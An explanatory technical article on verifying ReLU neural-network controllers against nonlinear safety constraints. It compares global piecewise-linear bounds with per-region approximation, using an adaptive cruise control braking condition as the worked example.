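# Global piecewise-linear approximation of nonlinear constraints in neural-network verification, compared with per-region approximation

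## What does it mean to verify a neural network against a nonlinear constraint?

Neural-network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in a given range. The proof covers rare inputs that testing can miss, on which a controller for a car or an aircraft might fail. Most efficient verification tools were built for linear conditions, such as "the first output is at least 3" or "the first output exceeds the second". The safety conditions of physical systems are often nonlinear, because the laws of motion produce products and powers of the quantities that a controller measures. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed.

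One remedy is to replace each nonlinear inequality with linear ones, chosen so that the verification tool misses no violation. The tool can do this separately for each case or region it examines (per-region approximation) or once for the whole input range (global approximation). In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use global approximation in a framework called Mosaic, implemented in a tool called N³V.

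### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the activation function is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On each region of inputs that activate the same units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

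A ReLU network is piecewise linear. For instance, the one-input network max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) equals 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 2 − x for x above 1. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units, though many of these patterns usually match no input.

A query is the formula that a user gives to a verifier. It consists of atoms, which are single inequalities such as x ≤ 5, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The verifier checks whether any input, together with the network's output for it, satisfies the formula. By convention the formula describes a violation, so if the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the network is safe with respect to that condition. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies a counterexample.

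Verifiers do not take formulas of every shape. Teuber and colleagues describe the usual restriction as a normalized form:

(input atom and input atom and …) and [(atom and atom and …) or (atom and atom and …) or …]

The atoms in the first part mention only inputs, and typically give each input a range. Those in the square brackets may mention inputs and outputs, and each group separated by "or" describes one way the network can fail. Take a network that scores three possible advisories to a pilot and recommends the one with the highest score. A normalized query could fix a range for each sensor reading and describe two failures, one where the second score exceeds the first and one where the third exceeds the first. Safety conditions from physics rarely have this form. The queries that Teuber and colleagues derived for an aircraft collision-avoidance system had up to 112 distinct atoms, nested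 up to nine levels deep.

### How solvers answer a query

A linear verifier decides queries made only of linear atoms on a piecewise-linear network. One family uses linear programming, which finds a point satisfying a list of linear inequalities or shows that none exists. A ReLU unit with input s and output r satisfies one of two linear alternatives, "s ≥ 0 and r = s" or "s ≤ 0 and r = 0". The verifier starts with loose linear constraints on the units and solves the resulting program. If the solution breaks the ReLU rule at some unit, the verifier splits the problem into two branches, one for each alternative. It drops a branch as soon as that branch's linear program has no solution. The answer is exact once every unit is settled, but a network with N ReLU units can require 2^N branches in the worst case.

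A second family of verifiers propagates the whole set of permitted inputs, usually a polytope (a region with flat sides), through the network layer by layer. An affine map turns a polytope into another polytope. Where the boundary of a ReLU unit cuts through the set, the verifier divides the set and propagates both parts. At the last layer it checks whether any part overlaps with the unsafe outputs specified in the query. The tool nnenum, on which N³V builds, works this way. Other tools divide the set less often by enclosing it in a simpler, larger shape, and refine the enclosure only when it is too coarse to settle the query. In both families the final check is a linear program, which cannot include a term such as v².

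A formula's logical structure needs a different technique, and the standard one is DPLL(T). It divides the work between a SAT solver, which handles pure true/false logic, and a solver for some theory T, here arithmetic. Consider the formula "(x ≥ 3 or y ≥ 1) and x² ≤ 4". The SAT solver treats each of the three conditions, called atoms, as a true/false variable, and might begin by setting x ≥ 3 and x² ≤ 4 to true. The arithmetic solver finds that no number satisfies both. The SAT solver records that these two atoms exclude each other and tries again with x ≥ 3 false and y ≥ 1 true, for which the arithmetic solver finds x = 0, y = 1. The loop ends when some combination has a solution or no combinations are left. Mosaic adapts this loop to neural networks.

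### The running example: adaptive cruise control

One car follows another in a single lane, and the car in front drives at constant speed. A network takes the distance p between the cars and the closing speed v as inputs, and sets the rear car's acceleration a, which ranges from −B (full braking) to a maximum of A. The cars must never collide, so p must stay above zero.

Suppose the car behind brakes as hard as it can. Its closing speed falls to zero after a time v/B, and in that time the gap shrinks by v²/(2B). Emergency braking is still enough only if

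p ≥ v²/(2B).

With B = 100, the value in the benchmark, this becomes p ≥ v²/200. A closing speed of 40 requires a gap of 8, and a closing speed of 80 requires a gap of 32. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is a parabola, so no finite set of linear inequalities can describe it exactly.

The network's output brings in further nonlinear terms. If the controller holds the acceleration a for a period T, the gap at the end is p − vT − aT²/2 and the closing speed is v + aT. As long as the car is still closing in, the choice of a is safe only if the braking condition holds again at that point:

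p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives terms in v², a² and v·a. The v·a term is the product of an input of the network and its output.

Teuber and colleagues obtain such conditions from a safety proof of the physical system. They describe the car in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. The program is a loop in which a controller picks any acceleration from a set of permitted choices, and the cars then move according to the laws of motion for at most T seconds. They use a theorem prover to show that no run of the loop ends in a collision. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop, which here is that emergency braking can still prevent a collision. They then turn the set of permitted choices into a formula over the old state and the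 new acceleration. The query for the network is "the invariant holds, and the network's choice is not permitted". If no input satisfies it, the network makes only choices the proof allows, so the safety guarantee also applies to the car controlled by the network, for trips of any length.

### Why exact solving of the whole network is not enough

In principle, verification does not require approximation. A ReLU network and its safety condition can be written as a single formula of real arithmetic. Existing algorithms, the best known being cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can decide any formula built from polynomial inequalities over the real numbers.

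The obstacle is running time, which in the worst case grows as 2^(2^V) for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, where V is the number of variables. This is 16 for two variables and about 4.3 billion for five. Encoding a network directly adds variables for its units. For a query with M atoms on a network with I inputs and N units, Teuber and colleagues put the worst case of this approach at 2^(M + 2^(N+I)), with the degree of the polynomials held fixed. For Mosaic they give 2^(M + N + 2^I). This is still exponential in the size of the network, but the doubly exponential part depends only on the number of inputs, which is two for the cruise control.

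They also ran the comparison in practice, on two cruise-control networks:

- Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown".
- dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT passed the 12-hour limit.
- Mathematica ran out of memory.
- N³V took 87 seconds on one network and 124 seconds on the other.

This test was small, covering two networks from one benchmark, and the winning tool's developers ran it. But six solvers failed where N³V succeeded in about two minutes, and the complexity bounds predict a gap of this kind. The result counts against giving an exact solver the entire network, but not against using exact solvers at all, since N³V itself calls Z3 on subproblems whose only variables are the network's inputs. N³V also does not reach the scale of modern networks. The largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 ReLU units. They covered its full input range, though, while tools that handle far larger networks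 often check only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs.

### What verifiers accept in 2026

Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf verifiers, including nnenum and the widely used Marabou, took only linear queries in normalized form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the common query format, VNN-LIB, was likewise a subset of a language for linear real arithmetic, and that a query could refer to only one network.

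Users who needed more could work around this by building the constraint into the network. One benchmark for electrical power grids appends layers that use quadratic and trigonometric functions to compute how far the network's prediction violates the physical constraints. The query then needs only a linear atom on the final output. This moves the nonlinearity from the query to the network, so it works only with verifiers that can handle such layers. Some now handle them well. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of this annual competition, solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances.

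The format has since changed. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB came out in 2026, too late for the eight teams in the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a grammar that lets users multiply arbitrary arithmetic expressions and nest "and" and "or" freely. The grammar has no division, but the braking condition can be written without it as 200·p ≥ v·v. It also has no "not", which is unnecessary because the negation of each comparison is another comparison in the language. It still has no trigonometric functions.

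Published accounts differ on how much of this is new. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the advances of version 2.0, while Roy and colleagues state that it offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The accounts probably differ because version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so each tool's developers decided what to accept.

A format that can express a polynomial does not oblige any verifier to decide it. The announcement *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* itself mentions separate logics for the subsets of the language that different verifiers may support. The best evidence of actual support is a benchmark in the 2026 competition named "adaptive cruise control non-linear", with one network and 50 instances, available only in the new format. Five tools appear in its results:

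| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

The competition report does not describe the benchmark, so only the benchmark's name suggests that the specifications are nonlinear, and only its subject connects it to the example of Teuber and colleagues. One tool produced 34 proofs and another produced 17 counterexamples, so at least one of the 50 instances must have received both verdicts. The competition's rules allow this, because a counterexample whose outputs meet the query only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns full points without counting against a tool that proved the property. Marabou and N³V did not take part, so there is no direct comparison with either.

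Even with these reservations, it no longer seems safe to say that the leading off-the-shelf verifiers accept only linear constraints. α,β-CROWN still uses linear approximation, however. It propagates linear bounds through the network, including bounds on its nonlinear functions, and recomputes them for the subproblems into which it splits a query. When a user gives it a polynomial constraint, the verifier therefore does per-region approximation internally.

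## When can linear constraints safely stand in for a nonlinear one?

Any linear condition that replaces the braking condition p ≥ v²/200 misclassifies some points. Whether a proof is still valid after the replacement depends on which points those are.

An atom is true at some points and false at others, so it corresponds to a set of points. Let R be the range under study, which gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. An over-approximation of the atom is a linear condition that is true at every point of R where the atom is true, and possibly at others. An under-approximation is a linear condition that, within R, is true only where the atom is true, though it may miss some of those points. Either one may join several linear inequalities with "and" and "or". In the appendix to their paper, Teuber and colleagues write a for the atom, ā for its over-approximation and a̲ for its under-approximation.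 Inside R,

a̲ implies a, and a implies ā.

The points where ā is true and a̲ is false form a band around the curve, and in this band the linear conditions alone do not determine whether the atom is true.

### Which direction a proof needs

A query describes a violation. If an over-approximation replaces one of its atoms, every point that satisfies the original query also satisfies the new one. So if the new query is unsatisfiable, the original is too, and the proof holds. However, the verifier may waste time on spurious counterexamples, which satisfy the new query but not the original. With an under-approximation, every counterexample is real, but an unsatisfiable result doesn't prove that the original query is unsatisfiable.

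Dropping an atom altogether can also be safe. Removing the second atom from "x ≥ 3 and x² ≤ 4" leaves "x ≥ 3", which is the same as replacing x² ≤ 4 with "true", the loosest possible over-approximation. This works only where "and" joins the atoms. In "x ≥ 3 or x² ≤ 4", deleting the second atom is the same as replacing it with "false", so the verifier would miss every violation covered by that atom. Mosaic therefore splits a query into cases of the form "linear part and nonlinear part" before leaving out the nonlinear part.

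Negation reverses the roles of ā and a̲. An over-approximation of "not a" must be true wherever a is false. The condition "not a̲" meets this requirement because a̲ is never true where a is false. The condition "not ā" does not, because it is false throughout the band, including at points where a is false. The cruise-control query needs both rules. The atoms of the invariant are not negated, so each is replaced by its ā. The atoms that describe permitted choices are negated, so "not a" is replaced by "not a̲".

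The same principle holds even if the substitute constraints are nonlinear. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) studies solvers that compute with small numerical errors. It loosens every condition in a formula by a small number δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. Any point that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the loosened one, so an "unsatisfiable" answer is correct for the original formula. A "satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm.

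The order of the steps matters here too. Gao and colleagues rewrite the formula without negations before loosening it. "Not p ≥ v²/200" becomes p < v²/200, which loosens to p < v²/200 + δ and so covers every violation. Loosening before negating would give p < v²/200 − δ, which misses the violations closest to the curve.

An approximation can also lie above the true function in some places and below it in others. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021), the work behind Mosaic's bounds, raises this objection to earlier methods that replaced a system's equations of motion with a model learned from data. A proof about the learned model does not carry over to the original system, however close the fit.

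### Bounds on a function and bounds on an atom

If u is an upper bound on f, the constraint u(x) ≤ 0 is an under-approximation of the atom f(x) ≤ 0, not an over-approximation, because every x that satisfies u(x) ≤ 0 also satisfies f(x) ≤ 0.

For f(x) = x² − 4 with x between 0 and 4, the atom f(x) ≤ 0 is true for x up to 2. On this range 4x is at least x², so 4x − 4 is an upper bound on f, and 4x − 4 ≤ 0 is true only for x up to 1. The line 2x − 1 never exceeds x², so 2x − 5 is a lower bound on f, and 2x − 5 ≤ 0 is true for x up to 2.5. Replacing f with the lower bound therefore over-approximates the set where f(x) ≤ 0, while the upper bound excludes some of its points. For atoms of the form f(x) ≥ 0, an upper bound gives the over-approximation instead.

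The main text of Teuber and colleagues' paper is easy to misread on this point. It puts the bar over the polynomial instead of the atom, and it uses the same barred inequality once where the argument requires a loosened condition and once where it requires a tightened one, so no single reading of the bar fits both places. The appendix removes the ambiguity by putting the bars on the atoms.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. An advisory is unsafe if no later advisory is certain to prevent a near-collision. An aircraft with constant vertical acceleration follows a parabola, so parabolas bound the region where an advisory is unsafe. The verifier, Reluplex, accepted only linear constraints, so the paper replaced each curve with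 straight segments. These were either chords, which join two points on the curve, or tangents, whichever made the unsafe region larger. Chords of an upward-bending curve lie above it and tangents lie below it, so an unsafe region below such a curve needs chords and one above it needs tangents.

Reluplex returned counterexamples for 3,957 of 42,032 queries, about 9%. Some may be false alarms, since a point can lie in the margin that the straight segments added to the unsafe region. The study also exempted states where every advisory is unsafe, because no network could do better there. The query excludes these states, so a sound approximation has to shrink the exempt region while enlarging the unsafe one.

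### A worked example with a step function

Teuber and colleagues illustrate under-approximation with the braking condition p ≥ v²/200, for closing speeds v from 0 to 100. They split the speeds at 50 and replace v²/200 in each half with its largest value there. This is 100²/200 = 50 in the upper half and 50²/200 = 12.5 in the lower half. The result is

(v > 50 and p ≥ 50) or (v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5).

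The linear constraint requires at least as large a gap as the nonlinear one at every speed, so it holds only where the nonlinear one holds.

The matching over-approximation uses the smallest value in each half instead. For speeds above 50, v²/200 is always more than 12.5, and for speeds from 0 to 50 it is at least 0. This gives

(v > 50 and p ≥ 12.5) or (v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 0).

Four points show how the conditions relate:

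| Closing speed v | Gap p | Gap needed | Under-approximation | Atom | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 8 | true | true | true |
| 80 | 40 | 32 | false | true | true |
| 80 | 20 | 32 | false | false | true |
| 80 | 10 | 32 | false | false | false |

The second and third points lie in the band. Suppose first that the atom appears plainly in the query, as part of the invariant. The over-approximation admits the point with a gap of 20, where even full braking cannot prevent a collision. The verifier may then falsely report the network's action there as a violation. The under-approximation would exclude the point with a gap of 40, where the car can still brake in time. A wrong choice by the network there would be a real violation, but the verifier would miss it.

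Suppose the atom is negated, so that a violation is a state where the gap is too small. A gap of 20 is a real violation. Replacing the atom with a̲ keeps this violation in the query, because "not a̲" is true there. Replacing it with ā would wrongly exclude the violation, because "not ā" is false.

Two steps approximate the curve crudely. With gaps from 0 to 100, the band covers a quarter of the rectangle of speeds and gaps. Mosaic normally uses sloped segments, which follow the curve more closely.

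### What the range restriction leaves open

The guarantee for the step function holds only within the range. At a closing speed of 200 and a gap of 60, the under-approximation is true, because v and p are both above 50. But the car needs a gap of 200 to brake in time, so the atom is false. A query that used "not a̲" would miss this violation. The over-approximation remains valid at every speed, but only because of the shape of this curve. In general, both bounds can fail outside the range. OVERT's bounds also hold only on an interval fixed in advance. Sidrane and colleagues note that the user typically chooses this interval.

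For this reason, Teuber and colleagues require the original query to imply R. A user can ensure this by adding each variable's limits to the query as atoms. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no violation exists inside R, but violations may still exist outside it.

This restriction also applies to the safety guarantee for the moving car. Teuber and colleagues add a check to the model that the state lies in R after each control period, and the model discards any run that fails it. The original safety proof remains valid because the check only removes runs. But the guarantee now covers only trips whose state is in R at every check, so a trip that fails one check loses the guarantee even if its state later returns to R.

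In the cruise-control benchmark, R allows gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The speed limits don't matter because the invariant requires v² ≤ 200p, so with a gap of at most 100 the relative speed cannot exceed about 141 in either direction. A trip can therefore leave the input range only when the gap grows beyond 100. A guarantee for the whole trip requires handling that case separately, for example by proving that another controller takes over at large gaps and returns the car to the network in a state that satisfies the invariant.

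The range also applies to the network's output. Teuber and colleagues' specification for the benchmark covers accelerations from −100 to 100, so an output of 150 would not count as a violation. One must therefore show that the network never produces a value outside that range. Sidrane and colleagues mention several ways to bound a network's output, including interval arithmetic, which carries the lower and upper limits of the inputs through the network layer by layer. If the resulting bounds lie between −100 and 100, the output always stays within the range that the specification covers.

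### How the wrong direction "verified" an unsafe network

Teuber and colleagues ran into the problem of approximating constraints in the wrong direction when they compared N³V with NNV, a tool that computes which states a network-controlled system can reach over time. They wanted to use NNV to prove that no trajectory starting inside the cruise-control invariant leaves it, which would guarantee safety for trips of any length. NNV does not support nonlinear constraints, so they needed linear replacements for both the starting region and the unsafe region.

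A violation here is a trajectory that starts in the first region and ends in the second, so the linear constraints must over-approximate both regions for the check to be sound. But the enlarged starting region includes states already outside the invariant. Trajectories from those states count as unsafe, so even a perfect controller would fail the check.

They therefore under-approximated the starting region, knowing this was unsound. They divided the region into strips 0.25 wide in the gap and discarded all speeds within 5 of the invariant's edge. They over-approximated the unsafe region, which is the correct direction, with a new line segment for every 1 unit of distance. With these settings, NNV "verified" a retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3. It also "verified" the original network, for which N³V had found concrete counterexamples.

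The discarded states were the ones where the network had the least room for error. At a gap of 2, the invariant allows closing speeds up to 20, but the margin excludes speeds between 15 and 20 from the test. The network chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. To stay inside the invariant until the next choice, a car at a speed of 20 must brake fully, at a deceleration of 100, while a car at a speed of 15 needs a deceleration of only about 34. A network that always brakes at 60 would therefore pass at every speed still tested but leave the invariant at a speed of 20.

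A smaller margin would leave fewer edge states unchecked, but any positive margin leaves some, and Teuber and colleagues report that the scheme cannot prove any system safe without a margin. This does not point to an error in NNV, whose result may well be correct for the smaller starting region, but that result is not a proof for the whole invariant. N³V approximates both regions in the sound direction, which produces false alarms near the edge, and then removes them by checking the original polynomial conditions exactly.

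## Why does approximating each case separately repeat work, and when is the repetition exponential?

A sound approximation of a case covers a larger region than the case itself. When two cases lie on either side of the same curve, their approximations both extend across it and overlap in a strip, which the verifier then examines twice.

### One atom, two cases

Suppose the cruise-control network must obey a two-part rule. If p ≥ v²/200, so that emergency braking can still prevent a collision, the network must not accelerate. If p < v²/200, it must brake at a deceleration of at least 90. A violation is then

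(p ≥ v²/200 and the network accelerates) or (p < v²/200 and the network brakes at less than 90).

A per-case method turns the two bracketed groups into separate queries, over-approximates the nonlinear condition in each, and passes both to a linear verifier. Let gaps and closing speeds both range from 0 to 100. The simplest bounds on the parabola are two parallel lines, the chord v/2 above it and the tangent at v = 50, which is v/2 − 12.5, below it. They enlarge the two cases as follows:

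| Case | Exact condition | Share of the square | Relaxed condition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom true | p ≥ v²/200 | 83.3% | p ≥ v/2 − 12.5 | 85.9% |
| Atom false | p < v²/200 | 16.7% | p < v/2 | 25.0% |
| Total | | 100% | | 110.9% |

The extra 10.9% is the band between the two lines, which belongs to both relaxed cases. At a closing speed of 80, the car needs a gap of 32, so a gap of 36 makes the atom true. But 36 is between the tangent (27.5) and the chord (40), so the verifier has to work out the network's behaviour at this point in both queries. The second query can also raise a false alarm here. A network that brakes at 50 obeys the rule, because the gap is still sufficient, but the relaxed second case counts this as a violation.

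This overlap arises when the cases are relaxed, not from splitting the query alone. In the splitting scheme of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, the two branches for a ReLU unit share only the points where the unit's input is exactly zero. Cutting the input range into boxes before approximating also avoids the overlap, because neighboring boxes share only their boundaries. Relaxed cases share a whole strip, and searching it a second time can take a lot of computation, because even one search may require exponentially many branches.

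### From one atom to many

A set of k nonlinear atoms has 2^k combinations of truth values. A per-case method relaxes each atom outward in every combination, using ā where the atom is true and "not a̲" where it is false. A point inside an atom's band satisfies both conditions, while a point outside it satisfies exactly one. A point in m bands therefore lies in 2^m relaxed cases if the query allows every combination, and in fewer if it does not.

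Most points lie in far fewer bands than the worst one, so the average matters more. Assume that each band covers a fraction β of the range and that the bands are independent, meaning that knowing a point is in one band says nothing about whether it is in another. Each atom then multiplies the average number of explorations by

(1 − β)·1 + β·2 = 1 + β,

and k atoms give an average of (1 + β)^k. With β = 0.1, this is about 6.7 for 20 atoms and about 117 for 50. With β = 0.01 and 20 atoms it is only 1.2.

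Real bands are rarely independent, and their arrangement changes the result a great deal. The average is lowest when the bands are spread as evenly as possible over the range and highest when they all cover the same points:

| Share covered by each band | Atoms | Spread evenly | Independent | All in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 10,500 |
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 6.7 | about 105,000 |
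| 10% | 50 | 32 | 117 | about 113 trillion |

If the bands keep their width, the number of explorations grows exponentially even with the best arrangement. A point lies in βk bands on average, and each extra band doubles the count, so the average number of explorations is at least 2^(βk). This average stays bounded only if the bands become thinner as the number of atoms grows.

Thinner bands quickly reduce the repeated work. Using two chords and two tangents instead of one of each shrinks the band around the braking parabola from 10.9% of the square to 2.9%. For 20 independent atoms with bands of these sizes, the average number of explorations falls from 8.0 to 1.8. But each extra segment adds linear conditions to the query.

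These figures count how often the verifier visits a point, which is only a rough guide to running time. A second visit takes little time where most ReLU units keep the same state, and much more where many of them switch.

### Combinations that cannot occur

The figures above assume that the method examines all 2^k combinations. Often many of them are impossible, and the cruise control has a simple example. If the network holds the speed constant for one control period of 0.1 seconds, the braking condition at the end of the period is

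p ≥ v²/200 + v/10.

This curve runs close to the original one, p = v²/200. With a chord and a tangent for each curve, 57% of the first band lies inside the second, compared with 11% if the bands were independent. So conditions from the same physics can overlap much more than the independence formula assumes. But the new condition is never true when the original is false, because a gap large enough for the new one is also large enough for the original. The two atoms therefore cannot take all four combinations of truth values.

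The method can drop such a combination only if it checks the original polynomial atoms. Checking the relaxed conditions is not enough, because any point in both bands satisfies all four relaxed combinations, including the impossible one.

How much an exact check saves depends mainly on the number of variables. Take k atoms of the form "p is at least some quadratic function of v". Two such curves cross at most twice, so the earlier curves cut the j-th curve into at most 2j − 1 pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, the total is at most

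1 + (1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2k − 1)) = 1 + k².

Of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty atoms, at most 401 can therefore occur. If a method discards the rest before approximating, no point lies in more than 401 relaxed cases. This is still a lot of repetition, but it grows with the square of the number of atoms instead of exponentially. For polynomials in general, the number of combinations that can occur grows only polynomially with the number of atoms when the number of variables and the degree are fixed.

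The growth is exponential when the number of variables rises with the number of atoms. For example, k separate pairs of cars might each have their own gap, closing speed and braking condition. The state of one pair does not restrict the others, so all 2^k combinations can occur and an exact check removes none. The bands are also independent, since each depends on different variables. If the query treats every combination as a separate case, the average is exactly (1 + β)^k. Few controllers studied so far have this structure; the cruise-control network, for example, has two inputs and one output.

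Logical structure removes further combinations. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived a safety condition for a car driving behind another on a highway. It distinguishes three scenarios:

- The car brakes at least as hard as its guaranteed minimum braking power.
- It brakes less hard than that but will still stop before the next control decision.
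- It brakes less hard than that, or not at all, and will still be moving at the next decision.

Each of the three scenarios has its own nonlinear condition on the distance between the cars. Only that condition matters in the scenario, so 3 × 2 = 6 cases are enough. Trying every combination of the three conditions in every scenario would mean examining 3 × 8 = 24 cases. N³V avoids such unnecessary cases by leaving out atoms whose truth value doesn't affect the case it is examining.

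Logic and arithmetic together can rule out most combinations of truth values, as they do in the collision-avoidance queries of Teuber and colleagues. The largest count came from the network used after an advisory to strengthen the descent to at least 2,500 feet per minute. Its query had 110 distinct linear atoms, which could in principle take about 10^33 combinations of truth values. The query's and/or structure left 39 trillion of these, and arithmetic reduced them to about 66,700. For the cruise control, logic left about 2,400 combinations, and arithmetic reduced them to about 86.

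These counts show that 2^k alone can overstate the number of cases by many orders of magnitude. They do not measure how often a per-case method would repeat work, because Teuber and colleagues counted after applying global approximation, when the atoms already included the shared linear bounds.

### Results that cannot be reused

Overlap would matter less if the verifier could reuse what it had already proved about a strip, and some solver designs do reuse earlier results. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that works through a list of regions. Whenever it proves that a region contains no violation, it can save an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that contradict each other. If the same constraints appear together in a later region, the solver can immediately conclude that they have no solution. N³V also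 saves unsatisfiable cores, along with combinations it has found to be satisfiable, when it decides which cases are possible.

This kind of reuse works best when the same constraints recur, and per-case approximation can prevent that. It chooses new lines for each case because a case often covers only part of the range, and a curve is easier to approximate over a shorter interval. But the new lines may not match those of neighbouring cases.

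Suppose a second nonlinear atom, once relaxed, limits the closing speed to between 0 and 60 in one case and to between 40 and 100 in another. Both cases also require p ≥ v²/200, and the method over-approximates this condition with a tangent at the midpoint of each range. The first case gets p ≥ 0.3v − 4.5, and the second gets p ≥ 0.7v − 24.5. Both are correct, and both cases include speeds from 40 to 60. There the two lines differ:

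| Closing speed | Gap needed | Smallest gap in the first case | Smallest gap in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 18 | 13.5 | 17.5 |

A proof that the network behaves correctly throughout the first case does not cover the point in the second case where the speed is 40 and the gap is 5. To reuse the proof, the verifier would have to cut the second case along the first case's line and check the leftover triangle separately. With many cases, the leftover pieces multiply, and managing them may take more work than starting again. A saved core that contains the first line does not apply directly either, because that line is not among the second case's constraints.

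An atom that appears in 2^k cases can end up with 2^k different linear replacements, and the method also has to compute all of them. Even a single set of bounds can take a noticeable share of the running time. N³V builds global bounds only once for each atom, yet building the approximation was still one of the two bottlenecks in a case study by Teuber and colleagues on steering a Zeppelin through gusts of wind.

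### What is known about the exponential claim

The claim that per-case approximation is exponentially wasteful comes from a brief remark by Teuber and colleagues. They write that approximating each case separately duplicates the exploration of the area between the two bounds, and that this "can lead to an exponential blowup for many approximations". They neither prove nor measure this blowup. Their experiments compare looser and tighter global approximations with each other and with omitting the approximate constraints, but they did not test a per-case version of the tool.

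The repetition can be exponential, as the example of the separate pairs of cars shows, but that does not mean it is exponential in practice. For a controller with few inputs, the repetition grows polynomially at worst if a per-case method uses an exact solver to discard impossible combinations, and thin bands can keep the average close to one exploration per point. A method that checks only the relaxed conditions has no such limit where many bands overlap.

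Later work does not appear to have settled how large the effect is. Prebet and colleagues applied the same tool to two highway-driving networks and reported running times of 3.6 and 1.9 hours and more than 11,000 counterexample regions per network. They did not compare global with per-case approximation.

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent measurement, though for a related problem. It studied what happens when a verifier encloses a region with slanted sides in a box. In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a dock, and the proof requires a certain function to be negative throughout a region with an octagonal cross-section. For one of the speed limits, the verifier's linear upper bound on this function reached +23.1 at a corner of the box outside the octagon, so the bound over the box proved nothing. Inside the octagon, the same bound never rose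 above −0.82, which completed the proof without splitting.

Across their benchmarks, using the exact region instead of the box reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of up to 47, so enlarging a region outward can add a lot of work for a modern verifier. This factor does not estimate how much work per-case approximation repeats, because the saving came from excluding points outside the region. Per-case approximation examines the points in a band more often than necessary, but those points do belong to the problem.

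## How do global bounds with implication constraints avoid the repetition?

Per-case approximation relaxes the boundary of each case separately, so the relaxed regions of neighbouring cases overlap and the verifier repeats work. Global approximation computes one pair of bounds per nonlinear atom for the whole range R and uses it in every case. The bounds consist of linear atoms, so the verifier can cut the input space along them, and pieces on opposite sides of a cut share no points.

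### Adding the bounds to the query

Mosaic starts from a query Q with nonlinear atoms a₁, …, aₖ. The query must imply R. For each atom, Mosaic computes an over-approximation āᵢ and an under-approximation a̲ᵢ, both valid on R, and builds a longer query:

Q and (a₁ → ā₁) and (a̲₁ → a₁) and … and (aₖ → āₖ) and (a̲ₖ → aₖ)

The arrow means "implies". Teuber and colleagues call this step Linearize. For the braking condition with closing speeds from 0 to 100, the tangent v/2 − 12.5 and the chord v/2 give these implications:

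- If p ≥ v²/200, then p ≥ v/2 − 12.5.
- If p ≥ v/2, then p ≥ v²/200.

The longer query has the same solutions as Q. It consists of Q and further conditions joined by "and", so every point that satisfies it also satisfies Q. Conversely, every point that satisfies Q lies in R, because Q implies R. All the implications hold inside R by the definition of the bounds, so every such point also satisfies the longer query.

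The proof fails if Q allows points outside R, because an under-approximation can be true there while its atom is false. Adding the implication "under-approximation → atom" would then remove those points from the query, along with any violations there.

The bounds are added as implications alongside the polynomial atom. This leaves the set of solutions unchanged, whereas replacing the atom with its over-approximation would enlarge it. The implications give the solver some facts that it would otherwise need polynomial arithmetic to discover. The approximation happens later, when Mosaic omits the polynomial atoms from the query it sends to the linear verifier and keeps them for an exact check of any counterexample.

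The implications also give the right bound whether or not the atom is negated. If the atom is true, ā must be true. If it is false, a̲ must be false, since a true a̲ would make the atom true.

### Which truth values can occur together

An atom and its two bounds have eight combinations of truth values. The implication a → ā excludes the two in which the atom is true and the over-approximation false. The implication a̲ → a excludes the two in which the under-approximation is true and the atom false. Four combinations remain, and all of them occur at a closing speed of 80, where the tangent is at 27.5, the parabola at 32 and the chord at 40:

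| Gap p | Under-approximation | Atom | Over-approximation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | true | true | true | inside |
| 36 | false | true | true | band |
| 30 | false | false | true | band |
| 20 | false | false | false | outside |

Without the atom's column, the two middle rows are identical. The linear verifier therefore distinguishes three classes of points: those where the atom is certainly true, those where it is certainly false, and those in the band between them.

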